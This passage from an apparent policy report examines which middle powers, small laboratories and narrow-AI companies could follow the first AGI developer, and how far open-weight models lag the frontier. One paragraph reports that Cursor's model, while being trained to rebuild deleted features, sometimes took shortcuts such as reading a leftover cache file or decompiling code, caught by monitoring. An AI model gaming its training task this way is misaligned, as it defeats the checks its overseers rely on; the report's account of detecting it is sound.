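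That criticism is fair. Leicht himself accepts that followers weaken American leverage and give users secure access when they don't need the best model. He would encourage followers through ordinary economic policy. A follower could also build AGI some time after the first developer.

### Chokepoints, alignment, specialisation and adoption

Other strategies cost far less. One is to hold a chokepoint, a part of the AI supply chain that others cannot easily replace, such as the lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML or South Korea's high-bandwidth memory. Winter-Levy and colleagues think such positions are valuable in almost every scenario and most valuable in the dangerous ones, so a government can invest in them without predicting which scenario will occur. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge points out that the chain also includes energy, raw materials, data centres and capital,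 which gives some countries more leverage than their size suggests. However, these positions can take decades to build. Taiwan's rests on investments it began in the early 1980s.

A second strategy is to align with the United States in return for guaranteed access. Forethought argues that it is unclear whether the United States or China will develop superintelligence first, or which would win the industrial expansion that followed, so the United States needs its allies' help and should be willing to offer something in return. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* adds that there is reason for optimism if AI's main value is economic, because the leader would then benefit only by spreading it through its own economy and ideally those of its allies. If AI's main value is military, the leader can keep its systems to itself.

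Leicht prefers this strategy to his own moonshot. He proposes that countries offer American laboratories about a gigawatt of data centres within one or two years, in exchange for access to new models on the same terms as the American market. He wants countries to make these deals with companies because agreements with the US government can get caught up in other disputes, as when talks over a technology deal with Britain ran into American demands about food standards. A laboratory with data centres abroad would also have a reason to lobby against restrictions.

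In the interview, Leicht argued that the June order had not broken such parity, since Americans had lost Fable 5 too. This reading is too generous, because the order barred only foreign nationals. If a company could check nationality, Americans would keep access under the same order, while the country that had built the data centre would lose it.

Specialisation means leading in one field of AI instead of in general models. Brookings' *Middle Power AI Agency* recommends physical and industrial AI, where American platforms are less entrenched, though China is already strong in robotics. The best openings are in regulated fields such as transport, health care and telecommunications, where buyers care more about reliability and control than price. Governments would pool whatever needs scale and commit to buying from one another, but each would keep control of its own applications. Foreign companies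 can also buy successful specialists. Chatham House cites Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014, which people in Britain saw at the time as a vote of confidence.

Finally, a country can concentrate on using other developers' models well. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete at this and even lead. According to Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026), a model close to the frontier is good enough for the great majority of uses, from manufacturing to shipping, although some military systems may need the very best. Relying on other developers' models is probably the best value for money when the frontier premium is small. When the premium is large, a country that has reorganised its economy around foreign models has more to lose if its access ends.

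None of these four strategies would create another AGI developer. If middle powers follow them, as Leicht expects, the capacity to build AGI will stay more concentrated than if they pooled their resources.

### Caffarra's criticism

Leicht followed the moonshot essay with *Alliance Engine*, which developed the alignment strategy. Under this strategy, American laboratories would supply the models and European manufacturers the factories, data and expertise, and neither side could exploit the other because each would need what the other had. Cristina Caffarra, an economist with experience of competition cases, replied in October in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) that this would only move Europe's dependence from the cloud into the factory. She thinks that whoever controls the combined system will take most of the profit, and she wants Europe to build its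 own stack, from chips to models.

In a November follow-up, *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she explained that each side's share of the profit depends on its bargaining power, which in turn depends on what it could do without the other. Suppose a factory and an American AI laboratory could earn 100 together. Without a deal, the factory could earn 40 using an open model and the laboratory could earn 20 elsewhere. The deal creates an extra 40, and if they split it equally, the factory ends up with 60. Once the factory has rebuilt its systems around the laboratory's model, it can no longer switch and would earn nothing without the deal. The deal now creates an extra 80, and an equal split leaves the factory with only 40, the same amount it could originally have earned without the laboratory.

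A contract might fix the original shares, but nobody can write one that covers every future model, price and government order. Caffarra goes further and argues that contracts almost never hold in the long term as circumstances change. That is too sweeping, since companies routinely enforce long contracts. Caffarra also points to Europe's experience with app stores and search engines, where businesses that built on American platforms expected fair terms and did not get them.

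Leicht had already accepted much of this in his June writings. He wrote that no economic incentive truly binds the current American administration and that Europe would never fully control its own fate under integration. He argues that Europe has to accept dependence if it does not spend $500 billion. If frontier models matter as much as he fears, a cheaper European system would not make Europe independent, while integration would at least give American companies something to lose.

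Caffarra argues that Europe does not need the frontier so badly, because open-weight models have narrowed the gap. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much more useful frontier models are than open ones. If the difference is small, European manufacturers can run open models on their own hardware and have little reason to accept a laboratory's terms. If it is large, refusing those terms could leave them with worse products than their competitors. In both cases, they would be in a stronger bargaining position if they kept a copy of an open model ready to use and designed their systems to work with more than one supplier. Caffarra's reasoning also favours chokepoints over industrial partnerships as a source of leverage, since the makers of advanced chips have no good substitute for ASML's machines.

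## Smaller companies and companies that began with narrow AI

Many companies already have part of what a frontier developer needs. A hedge fund may own thousands of AI chips, and a social network employs engineers who train large models every day, though only to choose which posts to show users.

| Type of company | Examples | Inputs it has | Inputs it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory founded by senior researchers | Thinking Machines Lab, Safe Superintelligence | Researchers, know-how from earlier jobs, investors' money | Compute, revenue |
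| AI application company | Cursor, Cognition | Data on how customers use AI, some revenue | Compute, experience of pretraining |
| Consumer platform | Meta, ByteDance, Xiaohongshu | Compute, money, engineers | At first, researchers and know-how in general AI |
| Robotics or driving company | Tesla, Physical Intelligence | Sensor data, and at Tesla also compute and money | Know-how in language models |
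| Trading firm | High-Flyer, XTX Markets | Compute, money, strong technical staff | Text data, know-how in language models |
| Hardware maker | Huawei, Nvidia | Chips, money, engineers | Data from users of general AI, and at Huawei enough good chips |

### Laboratories founded by senior researchers

Former OpenAI executives run the two best-known small laboratories. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, leads Thinking Machines Lab, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, leads Safe Superintelligence (SSI).

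Thinking Machines released its first model in July 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for each token, which the company trained from scratch on 45 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly half the estimate for Mistral's Large 4. The company acknowledged that Inkling was not the strongest model available. It offers the model mainly as a starting point for customers who pay to train their own versions on its Tinker platform.

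The next model, Inkling 2 Small, was much better. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, says it scored 31 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 13 for the earlier small model. That was the highest score of any open-weight model from outside China, but Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. In a company demonstration, Inkling 2 Small also fine-tuned a small Alibaba model by itself. It wrote the tests, prepared the data and corrected its own mistakes in 4 hours and 17 minutes, at a cost of $426. A small team can hand over some of its routine work this way, though the leading companies have stronger models for the same purpose.

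Thinking Machines is short of money compared with frontier AI companies. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that it was in talks to raise at least $1 billion, which would cover about nine days of Anthropic's compute bill.

SSI sells nothing and keeps its research secret. Nvidia invested in the company in July 2026, and SSI said the investment would increase its compute tenfold within a year. The company explained, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Press reports put the investment at $5 billion, on top of $7 billion that SSI had already raised (智东西, 2026, *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？*). Only 33 people listed SSI as their employer on LinkedIn.

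At $2.50 per H100-hour, $5 billion would rent SSI about 230,000 H100s for a year, so it could run serious experiments. Anthropic had at least a million at the end of 2025, but it needed some of them to serve customers. Nvidia decided to invest in SSI after seeing some of its secret research, which is mildly encouraging, although Nvidia also gains a customer for its chips. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) said SSI might unveil its first model in August, but no public release seems to have followed.

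These laboratories depend on a few people, whom richer companies can hire away. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of SSI, left for Meta in 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, co-founders of Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. A small laboratory probably has its best chance of building AGI first if the current approach turns out to be wrong. Yann LeCun, who left Meta and founded AMI Labs in Paris, is betting on this. If he is right, much of the leading companies' know-how would lose its value, though they would still have their chips.

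### Robotics, trading and hardware companies

Robotics companies collect data on movement and physical objects. These data are of limited help in building AGI, because this report's definition excludes physical labour. Robotics companies also tend to base their models on other companies' general AI. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, based its first robot model on PaliGemma, an open Google model for images and text. Tesla has far more compute, but Elon Musk is trying to build general AI at SpaceXAI instead.

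Trading firms look like stronger candidates. XTX Markets, a London firm, says its research cluster has more than 25,000 GPUs, which could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about four months if the chips were as good as H100s. The firm would have to learn to build language models and give up trading research that already makes money. The few trading firms with this much compute have little reason to try unless their owners want AGI for its own sake.

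Hardware makers can train their own models on some of the chips they would otherwise sell. Nvidia trains its own open-weight Nemotron models, but the frontier laboratories are among its most important customers, directly or through cloud companies. If Nvidia seriously tried to overtake them, they would have another reason to buy chips elsewhere. Huawei faces less of this risk because American companies do not buy its AI chips. In 2025 it showed that it could train a large general model without Nvidia, reporting that it had trained the 718-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 of its own Ascend processors. Huawei is limited mainly by the number of chips it can make, which it has to divide between its own models and its Chinese customers.

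### Redirecting compute and staff

The most direct way for a narrow AI company to move into general AI is to start pretraining a general model with the chips and engineers it already has. DeepSeek is the best-known company to have succeeded this way.

Before founding DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that used machine learning to trade shares. By 2021 High-Flyer had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, before the United States restricted their sale to China. In 2023 it set up an AGI laboratory that became DeepSeek. The fund supplied the chips, the money and engineers who knew how to run a large cluster. Its trading data was useless for training a language model, so DeepSeek had to assemble text and code. DeepSeek also hired many recent graduates from Chinese universities.

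DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and disclosed what the training had cost. The company used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had modified for sale in China, for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours:

2.788 million hours × $2 an hour = $5.576 million

Pretraining accounted for about $5.3 million of this. V3 activates 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model made by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model. DeepSeek later said this cost an additional $294,000.

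The $5.6 million that DeepSeek disclosed for V3 covers only part of what it spent to develop the model, though many people took it as the price of a near-frontier model. DeepSeek's own technical report said the figure left out earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and uses an assumed rental price for chips instead of what the company paid for them. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on GPUs, about 90 times the disclosed cost of V3. Some of those GPUs probably served other purposes, but a company that wanted to repeat DeepSeek's success from scratch would need a budget closer to the larger figure.

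Meta took the same route with much more money. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that Meta had run short of GPUs while trying to catch up with TikTok's video recommendations. So in 2022 it ordered enough for its own short videos, then doubled the order in case another need arose. The extra chips helped Meta move quickly into language models. It released Llama in February 2023, and by July 2024 it had trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 H100s, using 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

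That was more than eleven times the compute DeepSeek used for V3, which matched or beat the Llama model on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. Llama 4 then disappointed many developers in April 2025. Meta responded by paying $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and putting Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence laboratory. It also offered some researchers pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million. Meta still has no model in Artificial Analysis's top ten. Its recommendation business gave it compute and money, but it had to recruit much of the talent from outside.

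Several Chinese consumer companies have also made the change. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, trains its own Seed models. The delivery company Meituan released the 560-billion-parameter LongCat-Flash in 2025. A model from Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, scored higher than Mistral's Large 4 preview in October 2026. Xiaohongshu, a social platform also known as RedNote, released its first open model in June 2025 after training it from scratch on 11.2 trillion tokens. Companies that already own chips and employ machine-learning engineers therefore succeed at this change fairly often, though none of the ones described here has taken and held the lead.

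### Further training of an open-weight model

A company without much experience of pretraining can start from someone else's model. Anysphere, an American company founded in 2022, makes the programming tool Cursor, which originally relied on models from other developers. To build its own coding model, the Cursor Research Team compared several open models on their knowledge of code and the cost of running them, and chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). The team continued pretraining Kimi on data that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that resembled its customers' work.

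The team also tested whether the additional pretraining was worth doing. It trained three versions of a smaller Qwen model with different amounts of additional pretraining, then put each through the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after pretraining also earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning. Composer 2 scored 61.7 percent on Terminal-Bench, which the team described as comparable to leading systems. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, rivalled OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at coding for less money.

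Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. It admitted the omission after a developer found the name in its software. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and confirmed that the companies had a commercial agreement.

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of Composer 2's training compute, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 6 × 10^24 operations. If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor's own training used about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, close to what Mistral used to train Large 4 from scratch, so Cursor already had access to enough compute to pretrain a respectable model. Starting from Kimi mainly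 saved it time and reduced the risk of failure, because Moonshot had already solved the hard problems of designing and training a very large model.

Cursor, which began with code completion, moved from adapting models to general pretraining within about three years of launching its product, but it used another company's chips. In April 2026 SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and the two began training a much larger model. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor promised to train it from scratch with ten times as much total compute. In June its chief executive, Michael Truell, described a general model with 1.5 trillion parameters, trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to 智东西's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹”* (2026).

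### Reinforcement learning in one domain

The third route is to train a model intensively on one subject, such as mathematics, in the hope that it will reason better about everything. Subjects whose answers a computer can check are attractive because grading them is cheap and reliable.

DeepSeek showed that the training works well within such a subject. An experimental version of R1, which skipped the usual training on worked examples, improved from 15.6 percent to more than 70 percent on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The evidence that these gains transfer to other subjects is weaker. R1 did better than V3 on broad tests of knowledge, but DeepSeek attributed this mainly to better answers on science and mathematics questions.

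In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that most of those that were good at mathematics had improved little in other areas. When they trained a Qwen model on mathematics alone, reinforcement learning preserved or improved its other abilities, while training it to imitate worked solutions often damaged them. So some transfer is possible, depending on the method, but the Qwen model already had broad knowledge from pretraining, which a trading model or chess program lacks.

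Huawei and Xiaohongshu, two companies outside the usual list of leaders, both announced perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad in Shanghai, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each scored 35 out of 42 a year earlier, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Huawei's 42 points in a statement included in *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), a press release reposted by 中华网.

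Huawei's entry in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad was a system tuned for the contest rather than a general model. It translated each problem into formal mathematics, checked intermediate steps and called on tools for algebra and geometry (钟, 2026, *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*). The result shows that Huawei has strong engineers, but it is weak evidence that the system's skill would transfer to other tasks. Xiaohongshu's entry, dots-note-3.0, is a language model, so its score is better evidence of progress towards general AI. Even so, a contest with six well-defined problems covers a tiny part of cognitive work.

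While training Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted features from working programs and rewarded the model for rebuilding them. Cursor reports that the model sometimes looked for the answer instead. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught these shortcuts with monitoring tools. They would be harder to detect in subjects such as law or management, where nobody can write an automatic test for a good answer.

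### Companies that dropped out or lost their independence

Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and said the following March that its latest model came close to GPT-4 with 40 percent of the training compute. Within weeks, Microsoft had hired two of Inflection's three co-founders and most of its staff. Later in 2024, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and several of its other founders, and Google rehired the founders of Character.AI, which then decided to make more use of other developers' models. In China, Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.AI stopped training very large models in early 2025 and began selling services based on DeepSeek's models.

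Some of these companies exited for reasons other than poor technology. Inflection had good researchers and a competitive model, but too few paying customers to fund the next one. Cursor had plenty of customers but still sold itself to SpaceX. SpaceX completed the $60 billion purchase on 14 August 2026, according to 卜 in *SpaceX完成对AI软件Cursor的并购，交易规模达600亿美元！*. In its announcement, Cursor (2026) emphasised that it would have access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs.

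Such deals usually make the field more concentrated, because people and their know-how go to companies that already have a lot of compute. They can also strengthen a struggling developer. SpaceXAI had chips but was falling behind, and Cursor brought it a popular product and a team that knew how to train coding models. The two companies released Grok 4.5 together in July and Grok 4.6 in August, though neither model put SpaceXAI among the leaders.

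### Whether adapting a model is enough

South Korea's science ministry took a strict view when it eliminated Naver Cloud for using weights from Qwen, and there are good reasons to be strict. If Pachocki is right that most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, a company that skips this stage has left the most important work to someone else. Such a company also cannot fix a basic weakness in the model's design.

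Politics can also force a company that cannot pretrain its own models to change suppliers. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anysphere told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Switching is harder for such a company because few American open models could replace the Chinese ones.

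The opposite view is that the finished system matters, wherever its parts came from. R1 is the best example. Turning V3's base model into a leading reasoning model cost about 5 percent as much as training V3, and anyone could download that base model before R1 came out, so another company with the right method could have done it first. Cursor's results also suggest that later training can add real ability. Composer 2's average score and its best result over several attempts both improved during reinforcement learning. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* interprets this as a sign that the model was learning to solve new problems as well as becoming more reliable on old ones, though all of these problems were in coding.

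An adapter could therefore build AGI if somebody published a base model that needed only the right further training. This is most plausible in late entry, when open models may be only a few months or years behind the first AGI. An adapter could even be first if the missing step were cheap and the leading companies had overlooked it, but it would have to wait for a strong enough base model. Cognition, another maker of coding tools, trained SWE-2.1 from one of Moonshot's open models, according to a headline in AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*. If Moonshot and its competitors stopped publishing weights, Cognition would have to learn to pretrain a large model or find a partner that could, as Cursor did.

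## How far behind the followers are, and why

The open-weight models that companies such as Cursor and Cognition build on are usually some months behind the frontier. The number of other organisations that could follow the first developer to AGI depends partly on why this lag is so short and whether it would stay short without the leaders' help.

### Measuring the lag

Analysts measure a follower's lag by taking its score on a test and finding when a frontier model first reached that score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no open-weight model had scored higher since. The best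 American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was at a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days before.

Raschka uses the date when anyone could download the model. But Moonshot had offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps since about 24 October (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), so the company was only about 53 days behind.

Epoch AI made the same comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using its Capabilities Index. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them on many random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as level with an earlier frontier model if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples, which is a generous rule. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results on single skills, including cybersecurity. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, the nonprofit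 behind Firefox, fitted a trend to METR's data on how long a task models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called Mozilla's report partly advocacy.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, borrows a method from school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and finds the values that best fit the results if a model solves a task with probability

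p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then converts ability into points, and each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. In July, CAISI (2026) published a similar test of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu.

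*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures only hacking ability, using 70 short tasks and several simulated attacks on networks. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, combines 17 benchmarks. It sets thresholds on each benchmark and counts the months from when the first closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) crosses a threshold to when the first open model does. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later.

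| Measured by | Follower | Test | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 2 months at release, 3 by December 2026 |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | The same index | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open model on each day, January to May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months, or 6 if the open model must score higher outright |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
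| Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware | Open models, September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks in five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall, and cybersecurity alone | 6 months overall, 4 on cybersecurity |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models | Nine public and eight private benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public ones, 8 to 10 on private ones |

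### Why the results differ

Open models do better on tests whose questions are public. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one published mathematics contest, but on a private test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers of open models may train on problems that closely resemble the public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data.

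Artificial Analysis's main index shows the same effect. On 24 October, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index. Later that month, Artificial Analysis made the switch to more private tests that lowered the scores of Mistral's Large 4 and other open models by so many points.

But private tests may exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret usually run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Testers also run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early result. OpenAI has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the tests that the LessWrong post counts as private. The true average lag in the first half of 2026 was probably six to eight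 months, between the public and private results.

The lag also varies by skill. In UK AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model on short hacking tasks but only a seven-month-old one on a long network attack. Kimi K3's results in July were even more uneven. It beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind comparisons of website code, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described a test with 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

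The choice of benchmark can also create a false trend over time. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis (2026) argue that every benchmark belongs to an era. People design a benchmark to separate the models of the day, and developers improve on it until the best models all score near the top. A follower can then catch up on the benchmark while remaining well behind on harder work. They therefore measure three eras separately: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks. In each era, a leading company moved ahead with a new method and others then worked out how to copy it. Open models matched the first closed model of each era in half the time it had taken them in the era before.

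Three eras are very little data for a trend. The measure also compares followers with the first model of an era, which the leaders may have improved on several times before followers match it. Followers could reach that first model sooner in every era and still be just as far behind the newest one. But the idea of cycles fits the finding in *How far behind are open models?* that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek had just reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method, and has grown since.

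All these measurements use only models that outsiders can test, so they probably understate the lag. Anthropic's partners, for example, had an early version of Mythos two months before the public could use Fable 5. If that version was as capable as Fable 5, Amazon's Ergo was seven or eight months behind at release instead of six. Followers have unreleased models too, but they usually have less reason to hold them back.

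A measured lag also describes a gap that has already closed, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag does not mean that an open model will match Claude Fable 5.2 within 64 days of its release.

### Open weights as a route of spread

When a follower publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model the same day. Chinese developers turned to open weights while struggling to compete with ChatGPT under the American chip controls of 2022, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues). By July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). The ranking overstates their share of all AI use, because most people who use Claude do not go through OpenRouter.

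Low prices help these models spread. One run of UK AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

Developers cannot take back weights they have published. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it could not control how people would modify or use the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. This freedom also helps defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models refused to help.

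This route depends on the choices of a few companies, and they change their minds. Baidu switched from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has been moving towards closed ones. If the best Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the lag for everyone else would immediately double on Raschka's measure, from three months (the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro's successors) to six (the lag of Amazon's Ergo).

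### How followers keep up with less compute

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers like these can stay within months of the frontier.

The followers do original research, partly because a shortage of chips forces them to save compute. DeepSeek invented GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute and that other developers have adopted. Moonshot says it improved K3.1 Pro mainly by giving the Kimi K3 base model much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. But the leaders have more compute for testing ideas, and Google invented the Transformer and OpenAI built the first reasoning models. Original research therefore explains why the followers make progress, but not why they keep pace with richer rivals.

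Followers also copy methods, from published papers or by working backwards from what a new model can do. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Even a follower that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a large model with it. Moonshot could be faster with K3.1 Pro because it already had the base model. Followers that copy still have plenty of work to do. MiniMax and Zhipu, for example, still use more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

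Hiring spreads know-how that companies do not publish. It helps the leaders as well as the followers, because researchers move in both directions and the leaders pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

Distillation, by contrast, mainly helps the weaker side. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's answers, the Qwen model scored 72.6 percent on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 percent, so a very small model can't learn everything this way. Distillation also needs little data, perhaps 4 billion tokens for R1. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation can cut the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but less than ten.

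The formula for the delay that a smaller budget causes gives a rough idea of what this is worth. If the cost of a fixed capability falls sixfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about 15 months behind. Suppose distillation reduces the compute it needs by a factor of three to five. The remaining gap is between twofold and 3.3-fold:

log(2) / log(6) ≈ 0.39 years, or about 5 months

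log(3.3) / log(6) ≈ 0.67 years, or about 8 months

This is close to most of the measured lags. The match is partly luck, because the sixfold rate and the savings from distillation are both uncertain, but it shows that distillation could plausibly explain much of the followers' success.

More chips would also help, though they are not enough by themselves. Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot, yet its best open model is three months further behind. Amazon may have used only a small part of its compute for Ergo.

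### The dispute over distillation

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 and of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, Kratsios accepted that legitimate distillation is fair but objected to doing it covertly. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. The Next Web reported that on 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation.

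Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to a November report by Reuters. Developers do commonly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the practice is not in itself illegal. The disagreement is about permission and scale. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models, and International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026) reports that US officials warned some forms of distillation could violate intellectual property protections.

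Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic argued in July that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the frontier but cannot help them catch up or take the lead. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping the practice, though its claim is consistent with the calculation above.

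The timing limits how much Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5. Because of the June cut-off, the public had only about 18 days of access to it before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. That could be enough to collect examples for the last stage of training, but Moonshot must have pretrained its 2.8-trillion-parameter model earlier. It could also have used older Claude models for longer.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weak results at writing exploits support the accusation. Safeguards on public American models block much of this work, so if Moonshot had learned from those models, it would have had few examples to copy. However, a company that trained independently on little security data could get the same results.

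A delay at Z.ai is better evidence of dependence. The company planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but did not. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. If so, Z.ai was counting on the outputs of American models for its most important model. It still released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. That model is built on an existing one a quarter the size of GLM-5.5, and Z.ai says a new design makes it as good as much larger models.

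### Chip rules

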